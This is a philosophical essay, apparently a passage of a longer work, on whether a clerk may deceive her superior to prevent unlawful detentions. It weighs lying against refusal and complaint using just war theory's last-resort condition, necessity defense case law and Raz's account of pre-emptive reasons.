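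He argues against the entailment thesis with an example from the philosopher Joseph Betz. Police have surrounded a house where a murderer is hiding. They may storm it if he refuses to surrender, and they may kill him if he fights back. But Betz thinks they may not get him to surrender by falsely telling him they don't intend to prosecute him.

In Mahon's Kantian explanation, everyone, including the murderer, can agree to a rule that permits force against anyone who threatens innocent lives, if nothing else will stop him. Mahon holds that nobody can agree to be deceived, either on a particular occasion or in general, because the agreement would remove the trust that deception needs. He infers that coercion is sometimes permissible, while deception is always wrong. On this view, the clerk might be allowed to keep her superior out of the archive by force, but not to tell him that it is empty.

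Betz's example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. In it, the police make a false promise about a prosecution, and people have special reasons to want such promises to be reliable. Mahon cites Seana Shiffrin for her opposition to lying to hostage-takers, but she allows a person to lie to a would-be murderer about where his victim is, unless that person has first promised him the truth. If the police got the murderer to give himself up by falsely shouting that they had men at the back door, it is hard to believe that they should have shot him instead.

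The claim that nobody can agree to a rule permitting deception is also doubtful. In *The Right to Lie* (1986), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard discusses a murderer who conceals his purpose, comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Even if the householder had announced publicly that she would lie to murderers, her lie would still work, because this murderer assumes she doesn't know he is one. Similarly, a superior could accept a rule that clerks may deceive anyone about to misuse the registry. If he later broke the law himself, he could still believe a clerk he thought suspected nothing.

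This reply does not cover a superior who openly tells the clerk that the detentions are unlawful, since he would expect her to use the rule against him. Korsgaard also thinks that even the householder's lie violates Kant's principle about treating people as means. But *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* explains that, in her view, people should turn to a different Kantian test when following that principle would make them tools of evil. A way of acting passes this test if it would still achieve its purpose when everyone in the same circumstances acted that way, as the lie to the concealed murderer would.

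Mahon's point about the deceived person's helplessness is more persuasive than his absolute ban, and is a reason to count the deception itself as a harm. Adding 2 units for it would make the lie [8, 12], which still passes against refusal. The lie fails only if its total harm exceeds 9. An absolute ban can't be added to the table this way, because no finite number of units can represent a wrong that nothing outweighs.

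For the clerk, how lying compares with refusal matters more than how it compares with force. Refusing neither coerces the superior nor deceives him. Even if Bok's analogy shows that lying to him is better than using force against him, the lie is not necessary if refusing would protect the residents nearly as well.

The comparison with force is more useful as a check on the clerk's judgment. Korsgaard, in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, argues that lies and force are wrong in the same way, because both take away a person's decision about whether to contribute to someone else's purpose. She notices that people often lie for another person's good when they would never consider using force. She thinks such lies are justified only where force would be, as with someone severely incapacitated.

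Korsgaard sets aside lies that protect a third party, so her rule does not directly apply to the clerk. But the clerk could still ask whether the threatened wrong is serious enough that she would be willing to bar her superior from the archive. If it isn't, she may be considering the lie mainly because lying is easy.

Korsgaard's account also applies when the superior is innocent and would have torn up the order if he had known its purpose. She compares lying to stealing someone's voter registration card and voting exactly as its owner would have. The result is the same, but the owner has lost her right to decide. The clerk likewise takes a decision away from her superior if she lies to him when she could safely have told him the truth.

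### Milder and graver ways to deceive

The clerk can also mislead her superior, or withhold information from him, without telling a direct lie. Her options include silence, evasion, a misleading truth, a single lie and a sustained pretense, each usually more harmful than the one before.

Silence about the second archive does not normally give the superior a false belief. An evasive answer, such as "I would have to look into that," lets him know that he has not had a real answer, so he can press her or look for himself. If she misleads him with her truthful remark about last winter's flood, he can still ask outright whether the records are gone, and she must then lie, refuse to answer or give up the deception. If she had lied and said the records were gone, he would already have an answer to that question.

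A sustained pretense requires much more. The clerk might have to stage a search, forge a damage report and ask colleagues to repeat her story. She has to answer each new question with another lie, and many of the people she deceives had no part in the order. The pretense also becomes harder to abandon, because admitting one falsehood exposes the rest.

More harmful methods are often more effective, so the clerk must compare them in pairs, as Lazar does. If the remark about the flood would work as well as the lie and is even slightly less wrong, the lie is unnecessary, like the eleventh unit of harm in scenario A. If the superior is sure to ask a direct question, the remark has little chance of working, and the lie's better chance may justify the extra wrong.

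Philosophers disagree about whether a misleading truth is less wrong than a lie. Betz treats deception without lying as morally neutral, which he can do because he defines a lie as a deception that violates someone's right to the truth. If a teacher asks a student in front of the class about his father's drinking and the student denies it, he has not lied on Betz's definition, because the teacher has no right to know. Bok rejects this kind of redefinition. Under the definition used here, the student does lie, and the open question is whether the lie is permissible.

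Mahon's argument applies equally to lies and other deceptions, as does the test in Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie*. On that test, people cannot assent to an action that works only because of their ignorance. The flood remark depends on the superior's ignorance as much as the lie does. Taken literally, though, the test may also rule out silence about the second archive, which works only as long as he doesn't know the archive exists. Few people would say that the clerk must volunteer that information, so the test probably covers too much.

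A better reason for treating the lie as worse is that the clerk vouches for what she states. When she reports that the records are lost, she gives her superior a reason to stop checking. When she mentions the flood, he draws the conclusion himself and still has his ordinary reasons to check. The difference is one of degree, and it almost disappears if she knows he never checks anything. By the same reasoning, a lie told under oath, or after a promise to tell the truth, is worse than a casual one.

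### Open refusal

According to Korsgaard, a person can assent to something only if he knows what is going on and has some power over it. If the clerk openly refuses, her superior keeps both that knowledge and that power, because she withholds her help without using a false belief to steer his choices.

If the clerk's superior can easily give the task to someone else, refusing may achieve little, but that depends partly on her colleagues. Lazar describes three people under attack who can each survive alone only by killing an attacker, though together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. Each killing may be necessary from the individual's point of view, yet the group inflicts three needless deaths. Similarly, one clerk's refusal may delay the list by only an hour, but if the whole office refuses, nobody is left to compile it. Before she lies, the clerk should therefore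 consider whether she can safely ask the others to join her in refusing.

The main objection to refusing is that it may reveal what the clerk needs to hide. If the householder tells the murderer at the door that she won't say where his victim is, he will probably guess that the victim is inside. If the clerk refuses to list the residents, her superior learns that the records have survived and that she thinks someone on them is in danger. He may send the police to seize the registry that night, before anyone can warn the residents. If refusal left the residents one unit worse off than compliance would, it would become [2, −1] and would no longer be a serious alternative to the lie.

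Refusing first may also make a later lie useless. A superior who has heard the clerk object on Monday will not believe her on Tuesday when she reports that the records are lost. If she lies first and he detects it, she can still refuse, though with less credibility. Complaining to the inspector carries a similar risk if the inspector talks to her superior. The clerk cannot always start with the mildest option and work upward, so she has to compare whole plans, including what each first step would reveal to her superior.

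A refusal reveals the most when refusals are rare. If the registry's clerks never confirm what records they hold without a court order, the superior learns nothing about these particular residents from one more refusal. This practice can spare clerks the need to lie, but it must already be in place when the superior's order arrives.

Sometimes the superior already knows what a lie would hide. If he saw the files on their shelves that morning, a refusal will not reveal that they exist, and he is unlikely to believe a report that they are lost.

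## Must legitimate channels be exhausted first?

The clerk can compare complaining with lying without ever making a complaint. The last-resort condition seems to require that she also complain to the inspector, and fail, before she deceives anyone. How much this adds depends on which channels she has to try.

### Three readings of last resort

On the strictest reading, the clerk must try every legitimate channel, however hopeless. On a second reading, she must try every channel that has a reasonable chance of stopping the detentions. On a third, she may skip a channel if her evidence shows it would be useless.

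The last two readings lead to different answers when the clerk is misinformed. In the following table, the inspector's chance of stopping the order is assumed to depend on what he is really like, whether or not the clerk knows it.

| The inspector | Try every channel | Try channels with a reasonable chance | Skip channels that the evidence shows to be useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| He often stops unlawful orders, and she knows it | Must complain | Must complain | Must complain |
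| He is secretly in league with her superior | Must complain | May skip | Must complain |
| He is honest, but she has not heard that he replaced a man who rejected every complaint | Must complain | Must complain | May skip |
| He has told the staff that he approved the order | Must complain | May skip | May skip |

The third reading suits the clerk's position best, since she can act only on the evidence she has. It also puts the burden of proof on her, because knowing nothing about the inspector is not evidence that he is useless. If "a reasonable chance" is judged on her evidence, the second reading differs from the third only over complaints that are unlikely to work. A complaint with one chance in twenty of working isn't useless, but few people would call that chance reasonable.

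Michael Walzer, who wrote *Just and Unjust Wars*, objects that the strictest reading of last resort would rule out every war. There is always something else to try, so nobody can know that they have reached the last resort. A state can send another envoy, and the clerk can write another letter. *The Last of Last Resort* (Aloyo 2014) considers the reply that a state could run through all the peaceful options within a few hours. But most policies take time to work. The clerk could likewise write to the inspector, an ombudsman and her member of parliament in one morning, but if she lies that afternoon, she has hardly tried them.

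The strictest reading also requires pointless measures. Aloyo imagines a world of 26 states in which state A is committing crimes against humanity with weapons from state B. The other states can impose sanctions only on C through Z, which have nothing to do with the crimes. Requiring those sanctions before intervention would be absurd.

### Does last resort add anything to necessity?

Aloyo thinks the second reading is the most plausible, but he rejects it too. Suppose a country can achieve a just aim either by war or by economic sanctions, with the same chance of success. The war would kill 50,000 people and the sanctions would kill 100,000, and in each case half of the dead would be innocent. Last resort requires the sanctions because they are peaceful, even though they would kill twice as many innocent people.

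The example is plausible. Aloyo cites Joy Gordon's estimate that the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s killed between 200,000 and 500,000 people, though other researchers dispute such high figures. Also, if sanctions have a 51% chance of working and the enemy rearms while they are tried, a war fought after they fail may kill many more people than an earlier one would have. Aloyo would therefore drop last resort from just war theory and permit only the option that, among those with a reasonable chance of success, does the least severe harm to innocent people, whether or not it is violent.

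His argument also applies to the clerk, because using honest channels can hurt innocent people too. Suppose the inspector has to publish every complaint with the names of the people it concerns. Complaining would reveal to the whole town whom the police want, while a lie might expose nobody. Requiring the clerk to complain first would therefore expose the residents so that she could avoid lying.

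Walzer treats war as a last resort because it regularly brings horrors nobody predicted. Aloyo answers that such unpredictability is a reason to estimate war's effects cautiously, not to put every peaceful option ahead of it, and that peaceful policies can have unexpected effects too.

This answer is less convincing for deception, because a legitimate channel can both stop a wrong and show the clerk that she is mistaken. If the list is for a flood evacuation, the inspector may be able to tell her so. She could try to count this benefit when she compares her options, but the surer she is that the police mean to detain people, the less she will expect to learn by asking. A rule that makes her ask anyway partly protects against her overconfidence. So there is a reason to keep last resort as a condition on deception even if Aloyo is right about war.

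Philosophers also disagree about whether necessity is separate from proportionality. Uwe Steinhoff argues that just war theorists can merge the two, and he treats a means as disproportionate if it is too unreliable. Uniacke replies with the case of a passerby who finds children suffering from the heat in a locked car. He could smash the window with someone else's valuable antique war club. Saving the children easily outweighs the damage to the club, so using it is proportionate. But if he also has a brick that would break the glass just as well, using the club is unnecessary. If his only alternative is a screwdriver, which may not break toughened glass in time, using the club is necessary.

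The passerby is mainly predicting what will work when he compares the club with the screwdriver, but he is judging what matters more when he compares the damage with the children's plight. Uniacke finds the same division in the lifeboat case of Dudley and Stephens. The jury accepted that the sailors would have died if they had not killed the boy, but the court denied that killing him was the lesser evil.

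Steinhoff could say that using the club is disproportionate compared with using the brick. Uniacke thinks this changes the comparison from damage against rescue to one tool against another. Steinhoff's approach has some merit as a way of organizing the conditions, since Hurka and Lazar both express necessity as a comparison of harms and benefits. But Uniacke's distinction is more useful to someone who has to decide. The clerk can learn whether the inspector acts on complaints by looking at his record, but not by thinking about how terrible detention is. If she treats necessity and proportionality as one question, she may move too quickly from thinking detention is terrible to thinking she has to lie.

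### What courts count as a reasonable alternative

When a defendant pleads necessity, courts differ on whether any legal alternative defeats the defense or only a reasonable one, and the difference can decide a case. *The Climate Necessity Defense* (Vachon and Hamilton, 2024) explains that defendants in the District of Columbia and many other places must show that they had no legal alternative. In *United States v. Schoon*, a federal appeals court thought that petitioning Congress was always an alternative.

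In 2016 George Taylor, a clergyman and climate activist, organized a protest on railroad tracks in Spokane, Washington, against trains carrying coal and oil. Prosecutors charged him with trespass and obstructing a train. He pleaded necessity and pointed to years of lawful effort, in which he had written to members of Congress, delivered petitions, testified about railroad issues, lobbied the city council and worked on a local ballot initiative. An appeals court refused to let a jury hear the defense, holding that there are "always reasonable legal alternatives to disobeying constitutional laws."

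Justice Owens (2021) rejected this view for the majority of the Washington Supreme Court in *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court*. Owens reasoned that it would leave even the hiker in the snowstorm without a defense, because he could have lobbied earlier for an exception to the trespass law. Owens held that an alternative is reasonable only if it would be effective, so defendants need not exhaust every remedy. They can put the question to a jury if they offer evidence that they tried the alternative, had no time to try it, or had a history of futile attempts.

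Owens also discussed two earlier cases in which this part of the defense failed. In one, a man feared for his life after a shooting, but he had not called the police or shown that calling them would be futile. In the other, the defendant did call the police, and the court considered that call an adequate alternative to breaking the law. The clerk would face similar questions. If she had known about the order for a month, for example, she could hardly claim she had no time to complain.

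The ruling allowed Taylor to argue necessity to a jury but did not acquit him. According to the Allard School of Law in British Columbia, no climate defendant in the United States had won an acquittal on this ground as of 2023.

Canadian courts use a three-part test for the necessity defense, set out in the University of Victoria's *Trans Mountain Pipeline ULC v. Mivasair* (2022). Defendants must reasonably believe that they face a clear and imminent peril, they must have no reasonable legal alternative, and the harm they do must be proportional to the harm they avoid. Howard Breen and Melanie Murray relied on this defense at their 2023 trial over disruptive climate protests on Vancouver Island. The judge, Ronald Lamperson, was the first in Canada to let climate activists call experts in support of it, according to The Tyee's *Climate Change Activists Convicted Civil Disobedience* (2024).

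One of the experts, the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee, distinguishes two ways in which a legal alternative can be futile (Brownlee 2023, *Expert Report*). It is absolutely futile if it could never work, as standing on one's head will never cure cancer. It is relatively futile if it could work in principle but is too slow to keep up with the crisis. Throwing one bucket of water at a time on a burning house may eventually put out the fire, but by then the house will be gone.

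Brownlee argues that relative futility is the right test. If only absolute futility counted, civil disobedience could never be justified in a democracy, because people can always vote. By her test, if the police are coming on Friday, the clerk may skip an honest inspector who takes six weeks to decide a complaint. Brownlee also thinks that if many people have already tried an approach and failed, a newcomer need not repeat it before trying something else. The court accepted parts of her general account of civil disobedience as evidence, but those parts did not include her analysis of futility.

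Lamperson rejected the defense in May 2024, according to CTV News' *Judge rejects 'necessity defence' from B.C. climate activists charged in disruptive protests*. He agreed that climate change threatens life everywhere but found that the threat had not taken away the defendants' ability to act freely. They had chosen where, when and how to protest. He also thought it unclear whether their illegal protests had achieved more than lawful ones.

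The two courts differ partly because they understand necessity differently. The Canadian defense excuses acts that are "morally involuntary," so evidence that the defendants made careful choices counts against them. The Washington defense applies when defendants reasonably broke the law to avoid a greater harm, and careful choices help show that they did. A clerk who weighs her options and plans her lie would probably fail the Canadian test, though she might pass Washington's. Washington's version is the better guide to whether she may lie, because it treats necessity as a justification.

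More recent rulings have done little to help protesters on this point. In April 2026 a California appeals court upheld an animal-rights activist's conviction for trespass and rejected his necessity defense as a matter of law. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense”* explains that the defense in California requires an emergency with a threat of physical harm and no legal alternative. In England, the court in *R v Hallam* (2025) decided climate protesters' appeals on another issue, how judges should treat a conscientious motive in sentencing. Garden Court Chambers' *Climate protest and conscientious motivation after R v Hallam* discusses that issue.

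Ireland's Court of Appeal went further against protesters in the case of Dan Dowling, who had entered Shannon Airport to protest against American military aircraft. Irish Legal News' *Court of Appeal* reports that the court held in 2025 that nobody can rely on an act of "direct action" as part of a necessity defense. The Irish Times' *‘Peace activist’ successfully appeals Shannon Airport criminal trespass conviction* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court allowed Dowling's appeal in 2026 on the narrower ground that prosecutors had alleged he trespassed in order to commit criminal damage, and the jury had acquitted him of that damage.

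### When a complaint would give the deceiver away

Brownlee rejects Rawls's requirement of fair notice because warning the authorities often prevents people from carrying out their plans. She makes an exception for protests that would interfere with emergency services, which should hear about them in advance.

Taylor did notify the railroad, and he still stopped work in the train yard for 45 minutes. The clerk's lie would fail if she announced it beforehand. Even a complaint that never mentions lying could make it fail if the inspector talks to her superior and he guesses who complained.

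How much this matters depends on how well the channel works. Suppose, as before, that a lie told at once has a 60% chance of preventing the detentions. If the clerk complains first and lies only if the complaint fails, her chance of preventing them is c + (1 − c)r, where c is the chance that the complaint succeeds and r is the chance that a lie still works after it has failed.

| Complaint succeeds (c) | Later lie works (r) | Complaining first prevents the detentions |
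|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 66% |
| 15% | 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |

With the weak channel, complaining first protects the residents better than lying at once only if r stays above about 53%. With the strong channel, r can fall to 20% before complaining first leaves them worse off, and half the time the clerk will not have to lie at all. The risk of alerting her superior is therefore a good reason to skip a channel only if the channel is weak. The figures do not account for the fact that the clerk could also complain after a failed lie, though the inspector may then be reluctant to trust her.

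The clerk also needs evidence that the inspector would alert her superior. It might be enough that the inspector once passed on a complainant's name, or that the rules require him to send each complaint to the official it concerns. But if she could also complain to an ombudsman who is unlikely to alert her superior, she has no excuse for not doing so.

People can often use a channel without drawing attention to themselves. The clerk might complain anonymously or consult a lawyer bound by confidentiality. She can also ask her superior what the list is for, as any clerk might. If he mentions the flood, she learns that she was mistaken, and she has revealed very little by asking.

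Sometimes she can lie first and complain afterwards. She reports that the records are lost, then goes to the inspector the same afternoon and tells him everything, including the lie. The lie has to last only until he decides. If he shows her an evacuation plan, she can produce the records before the water rises. This works only if the inspector keeps her secret for a few days, but it lets her protect the residents and still change course if he shows her she is wrong.

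This excuse is easy to abuse because almost any honest approach to an authority reveals something, so a person who would rather lie can usually claim that a complaint would have given her away. Walzer worried that there is always one more thing to try. The excuse carries the opposite risk, that someone who relies on it may decide nothing is ever safe to try. Experience will not correct her, because if the clerk never goes to the inspector, she never finds out that he would have stopped the order, and her next lie will seem just as necessary.

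Open protesters can answer such doubts with a record of what they have tried, as Taylor did with his letters and petitions. The clerk may be unable to build one without alerting her superior, but she can use Brownlee's point about other people's efforts. If three colleagues complained to this inspector about similar orders and he did nothing, she has good evidence that the channel doesn't work, without revealing anything herself. The complaints do need to be similar, because an inspector who ignores grievances about overtime may still act to prevent unlawful detentions.

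### Spying as a first resort

Intelligence agencies routinely face the alerting problem, since asking a hostile army for its plans would put it on guard. Just intelligence theory adapts the conditions of just war theory to intelligence work. Ross Bellaby, one of its main defenders, keeps a version of last resort: an agency should use more harmful ways of collecting information only when less harmful ones will not do. For instance, it should search public sources before it sends in an agent under a false identity. Critics object that gathering intelligence should be a first resort, because a state needs information to tell whether it faces a threat, and knowing more may help it avoid a war.

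People can gather information without deceiving anyone, so there is less conflict here than there seems to be. The clerk should find out what the list is for before she does anything else, and she wrongs nobody by reading files that her job entitles her to read. If she phones the police pretending to be an officer, she is already deceiving someone and needs a reason for not using an honest source. Still, lying to discover the plan has an advantage over falsely reporting that the records are lost, because it may show her that she is wrong.

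Agencies can also have their reasons checked in secret. In many countries they need permission from a judge or minister to tap a telephone, and the target does not hear about the request. If the registry gave its clerks an independent adviser they could consult just as confidentially, a clerk who lied without consulting him could rarely use the excuse that asking would have given her away.

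## What if the authority has already considered the choice?

Suppose the clerk does consult a confidential adviser, and he tells her that the detentions are lawful. The legislature authorized them last month, and in the same debate it voted down a proposal to let registry staff withhold records on grounds of conscience. The clerk still thinks the detentions are a serious wrong. But the legislature, which has the recognized power to decide, has considered the choice she faces and decided against withholding. In a criminal court, this would usually defeat a plea of necessity under the rule of legislative preclusion.

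### Section 3.02(1) of the Model Penal Code

Clause (a) of the Code's section on choice of evils requires the defendant to have avoided a greater harm. A defendant who meets that requirement may still lose the defense under either of two further clauses, which Schwartz prints in full. Clause (b) denies it if the Code, or the law defining her offense, already provides an exception or defense for the specific situation. Clause (c) denies it if a legislative purpose to exclude the justification "otherwise plainly" appears.

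Clause (b) stops defendants from using the general defense to escape the limits of a specific one. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302* describes a case in which a defendant could not have the jury consider choice of evils, because the state's rules on self-defense already covered his situation. Similarly, if the registry law let clerks withhold any record that a judge had sealed, a clerk without a sealing order would have trouble pleading necessity instead. Clause (c) covers choices that lawmakers made in some other way. A prosecutor could use the vote against the conscience exemption as evidence of such a choice.

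Few American legislatures adopted this scheme. In *Codifying Necessity*, Hoffheimer (2007) found that the federal government and most states had refused to enact any necessity defense, and that the states with a statute heavily restricted the defense. He calls the Code's version "bad law almost everywhere." The *Pennsylvania Crimes Code* follows the Code's wording closely, while Hawaii's *Choice of evils* also requires the harm to be imminent.

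Preclusion is much more widespread than the Code's wording, because courts apply it without a statute. Robinson, Kussmaul and colleagues (2015), in *The American Criminal Code*, surveyed the country's 52 bodies of criminal law and found that at least 45 recognize some form of the defense. They list 31 that refuse the defense when the defendant's choice conflicts with one the legislature has made, although only a minority of jurisdictions state this in their codes. Courts have often applied preclusion to defendants in medical marijuana cases and to anti-abortion protesters.

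The rule follows from the purpose of the defense, which is to supply exceptions that lawmakers did not foresee. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit explained in *United States v. Schoon* (1991) that the defense lets people act as "individual legislatures." Schwartz quotes a test from the legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan, who would let a defendant choose the lesser evil if the legislature would have authorized her conduct had it considered the situation. Because this test relies on a guess about what lawmakers would have decided, a defendant can no longer claim to be filling in for them once they have decided the question themselves.

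### United States v. Schoon

On December 4, 1989, thirty people entered the Internal Revenue Service office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest American involvement in El Salvador. They chanted "keep America's tax dollars out of El Salvador," splashed fake blood on the counters, walls and carpet, and obstructed the office's work. A federal officer told them several times to leave, and arrests followed. Gregory Schoon, Raymond Kennon and Patricia Manning were tried by a judge without a jury. They offered testimony about conditions in El Salvador and argued that they had acted to prevent further bloodshed there. The judge accepted that their motives were purely humanitarian but rejected the necessity defense as a matter of law and convicted them.

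The Ninth Circuit could have upheld the convictions because these defendants had not established the elements of the defense. Instead it ruled out the defense for all indirect civil disobedience, meaning protest in which people break a law, or interfere with a policy, other than the one they object to. The Tucson protesters did not object to the law against obstructing a tax office. The black and white protesters who sat at segregated lunch counters engaged in direct disobedience, because they broke the rule they opposed. The court said it would also be direct disobedience to physically block the delivery of a suspected carcinogen that a city council had ordered added to the drinking water.

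Judge Boochever's majority opinion gave three grounds for the new rule. One was that the protesters had no legally cognizable harm to prevent. The existence of a constitutional law or policy cannot count as a harm, he reasoned, and the general harms that flow from it are too insubstantial. He noted that nobody had claimed the El Salvador policy was unconstitutional or improperly adopted. He also wrote that the law could not function if people could rely on their own values to decide which harms justify a crime.

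The protest also had no direct effect on the killing. Fake blood on a tax office's carpet could help Salvadorans only if Congress then changed its mind, whereas a prisoner who runs from a burning cell saves his life just by running.

Finally, petitioning Congress always remained a legal alternative. The court admitted that alternatives must normally be reasonable, so a prisoner need not wait in a burning cell hoping to be rescued. But where the harm is a policy, the court treated the possibility of congressional action as enough, however unlikely. That standard is close to the strictest reading of last resort.

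The majority also had practical reasons for a blanket rule. Trial judges were wasting time on hopeless claims and straying into foreign and military policy, and protesters who counted on the defense were misjudging the risk of conviction. The court suspected that many of them mainly wanted a public hearing for their cause. Judge Fernandez agreed with the result but thought the circuit's earlier decisions did not allow a blanket rule. He also doubted the majority's claim that the defense rests only on maximizing social good. If it did, he suggested, one might question whether letting a condemned mass murderer escape from a prison fire does any good.

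The clerk's lie resembles the blockade of the carcinogen more than the protest in Tucson. It directly keeps the list from the police, and works even if no legislator changes his mind. Detaining forty residents is also a much more concrete harm than the existence of a policy. So *Schoon*'s rule does not cover her, and two of its three grounds hardly apply to her case. Boochever's worry about private values does apply, since the clerk and the legislature agree on what will happen to the residents but disagree about whether it is worth it.

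### Marijuana and clean needles

The Supreme Court faced a direct clash of this kind ten years later. California voters had passed a measure in 1996 allowing seriously ill people to use marijuana on a doctor's recommendation, and a nonprofit cooperative in Oakland began supplying them. The federal government obtained an order to stop the cooperative, which openly carried on. It argued that nothing else relieved some patients' severe pain.

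The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), held that medical necessity was no defense to making or distributing marijuana. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that, on any understanding of necessity, the defense fails once the legislature has made a "determination of values." Congress had put marijuana in the most restrictive class of drugs and made an exception only for government-approved research. It allowed doctors to prescribe many other dangerous drugs. The statute did not mention necessity, but Thomas thought Congress did not need to exclude the defense explicitly.

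The cooperative replied that a drug with no generally accepted medical use might still help a particular patient. Thomas rejected that reading of the statute. Justice Stevens, joined by two colleagues, agreed that distributors had no defense but wanted to leave open whether a patient might have one if there were no other way to avoid starvation or extraordinary suffering. His caution makes sense, because lawmakers who decide that a drug has no general medical value may never have considered a patient who would starve without it.

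Harry Leno and Robert Ingalls broke a Massachusetts law that legislators were still arguing about. It prohibited distributing hypodermic needles without a prescription. Leno, a recovering addict, set up a needle exchange in the city of Lynn in 1990 to slow the spread of AIDS, and Ingalls joined him. Every Wednesday evening they collected between 150 and 200 dirty needles and gave out clean ones, which they had bought legally in Vermont. The police arrested them in June 1991.

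At their trial, an epidemiologist testified that needle exchanges save lives and that no study had found them harmful. A health official from New Haven, Connecticut, said Yale researchers estimated that her city's program had cut new infections among participants by 33%. The research director of the legislature's health committee said that lawmakers had spent several years considering whether to repeal the prescription rule, and that different branches and committees had approved some of the bills. The judge refused to let the jury consider necessity because the legislature was apparently "still considering this issue."

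In *Commonwealth v. Leno* (1993), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the convictions. Its test for necessity excludes cases in which the legislature has made "a clear and deliberate choice regarding the values at issue." But the court relied mainly on other elements of the test, holding that the danger was long-term and debatable rather than imminent, and that the defendants could have petitioned the legislature or used a popular initiative to change the law. It also said that judges must defer to the legislature's policy on drug equipment, whether or not the policy is wise.

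The court was right not to rely on preclusion alone, because a legislature that keeps passing bills back and forth has not made a clear choice. The legislature authorized a pilot needle exchange program in the same year as the ruling, according to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Commonwealth v. Landry* (2002).

### Raz on pre-emptive reasons

A court can refuse to hear a plea of necessity without showing that the defendant acted wrongly. In *On the Necessity Defense in a Democratic Welfare State*, Coca-Vila (2023) defends a fairly strict version of preclusion but says expressly that it is a thesis about criminal law. He does not claim that people have a moral duty to obey every democratic law. Such a duty would be hard to defend, since the US Congress had fully considered the return of escaped slaves before requiring it, and the Swiss government had decided to close its border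 when Paul Grüninger, a police captain, backdated the papers of Jewish refugees so that they could stay.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz offers a moral reason to defer that does not depend on courts. He imagines two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, who is supposed to decide based on the reasons that apply to them, such as who promised what. Once he has decided, they should act on his decision and not on those reasons. If each acted on their own view of the promises instead, there would have been no point in asking the arbitrator.

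Raz concludes that a legitimate authority's directive is a pre-emptive reason. It replaces the reasons that the authority was meant to weigh, and the person under the authority should not weigh it alongside them. Suppose the registry must decide whether to give a hospital the addresses of former patients. The superior weighs the patients' privacy against their health and tells the clerk to release the addresses. If the clerk then withholds them because she cares more about privacy, she is counting a reason that her superior has already counted.

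She could instead give his order a good deal of weight but still follow her own judgment when she feels strongly enough. Raz's reply depends on the superior being the better judge, which is also Raz's test of whether the superior has authority. Suppose they each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about releasing records. He is right 90% of the time, she is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 300 times, and he will be right in 225 of those cases and she in 75. She therefore does worse by following her own judgment when they disagree, unless she can tell which 75 cases she has right.

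A person can sometimes see that a directive is mistaken without going through all the reasons again. Raz distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones, using the example of a long sum. An answer could be wrong by thousands and nobody would notice without redoing the addition. Another could be only slightly wrong, but obviously so, because it is a whole number and exactly one of the figures added was a fraction. Because clear mistakes can be spotted this easily, she could disregard directives that contain them and still treat the rest as pre-emptive. For example, a clerk ordered to release the file of someone who died last year, so that a doctor can examine him, does not have to reconsider the value of privacy to see that something has gone wrong.

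This gives the clerk a way to check her reasons for lying. If the legislators heard and rejected all her objections to the detentions, she is only trying to reopen a question they have already decided. She needs to find something wrong with the decision itself. Raz's example of an arbitrator allows for this. The parties may ignore his ruling if he took a bribe or was drunk, or if important new evidence turns up.

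### When the decision does not settle the matter

The authority may never have considered a case like hers. Coca-Vila distinguishes typical risks, which lawmakers had in mind when they made a rule, from atypical ones, which they did not. A person who sells cannabis to a sick man for his pain has no necessity defense, because legislators knew about such patients when they banned the drug. But a father may steal a newly developed medicine to save his son if the health service has not yet decided whether to cover it. His permission ends as soon as the authorities make that decision. Coca-Vila also warns against assuming that every gap reflects a decision. For example, a parliament that limits spending on mountain rescue has not decided that stranded climbers must freeze rather than shelter in an empty cabin.

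Suppose the registry law requires clerks to give the police any record they request, and legislators passed it to help find missing persons. That doesn't mean they approved its use for mass detentions. But the clerk could make any case look unforeseen by describing it in enough detail, since legislators never considered these forty residents individually. Under Ferzan's test, the clerk should ask whether the new detail would have changed the lawmakers' minds, not just whether they overlooked it.

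The legislators may instead have considered the right question but lacked crucial facts. Perhaps they authorized the detentions because the police told them that the residents had met to plan an attack, but the registry's records prove that the residents were abroad that week. Important new evidence like this would release Raz's parties from the arbitrator's ruling. It also gives the clerk a reason to get the records to someone who can reopen the decision. If she says that the records are lost, she hides the evidence that would correct the mistake. She has a case for lying only if the police would act before anyone could read the records, and even then she needs to keep the records safe.

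She also has less reason to defer to the decision if the legislature shut out those affected by it. The argument from equal respect, which Sepe takes from Christiano, depends on everyone having had a say. In *Schoon*, the Ninth Circuit mentioned that nobody had systematically kept the protesters out of the democratic process. But the protesters were acting on behalf of Salvadorans, who had no vote in American elections. The court did not discuss whether that mattered.

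Excluding people from a decision that affects them removes one reason for deferring to it, but does not prove that the decision is wrong. If exclusion mattered too much, no foreign policy would bind the citizens who dislike it, because foreign policy affects foreigners who have no vote on it. If the residents are foreigners without a vote, the clerk still has to show that detaining them violates their rights, although she cannot be told that they had their chance to object.

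Finally, the authority may itself be the wrongdoer. In the original case, where the detentions are unlawful, preclusion helps the clerk, because the lawmakers have already forbidden the police to do this. Coca-Vila accepts necessity in some cases where officials subvert the law they are supposed to apply. If a corrupt official sells public housing for bribes, an honest applicant may occupy an empty apartment when complaining to the police or prosecutors would be useless. Coca-Vila also allows a prisoner to escape if a new law lets the police hold him forever in plain violation of the constitution. He limits this to laws that break an express constitutional command, since otherwise anyone could call a law unconstitutional and disobey it.

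That limit is sensible for judges but too narrow for morality, since a constitution can itself protect a grave wrong, as the American one once protected slavery. The clerk can still use the idea behind it. She has little reason to defer to an authority's decision when the wrong is so clear that she need not reweigh everything the authority weighed. Locking people up for their religion is such a wrong. Whether to quarantine people during an epidemic is for health officials to decide, even though their decision may turn out to be a mistake.

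### When the deceiver controls the facts

So far, the clerk's reasons for disobeying would support an open refusal just as well as a lie. A lie raises a further difficulty because the authority bases its decisions on what people, including the clerk, tell it.

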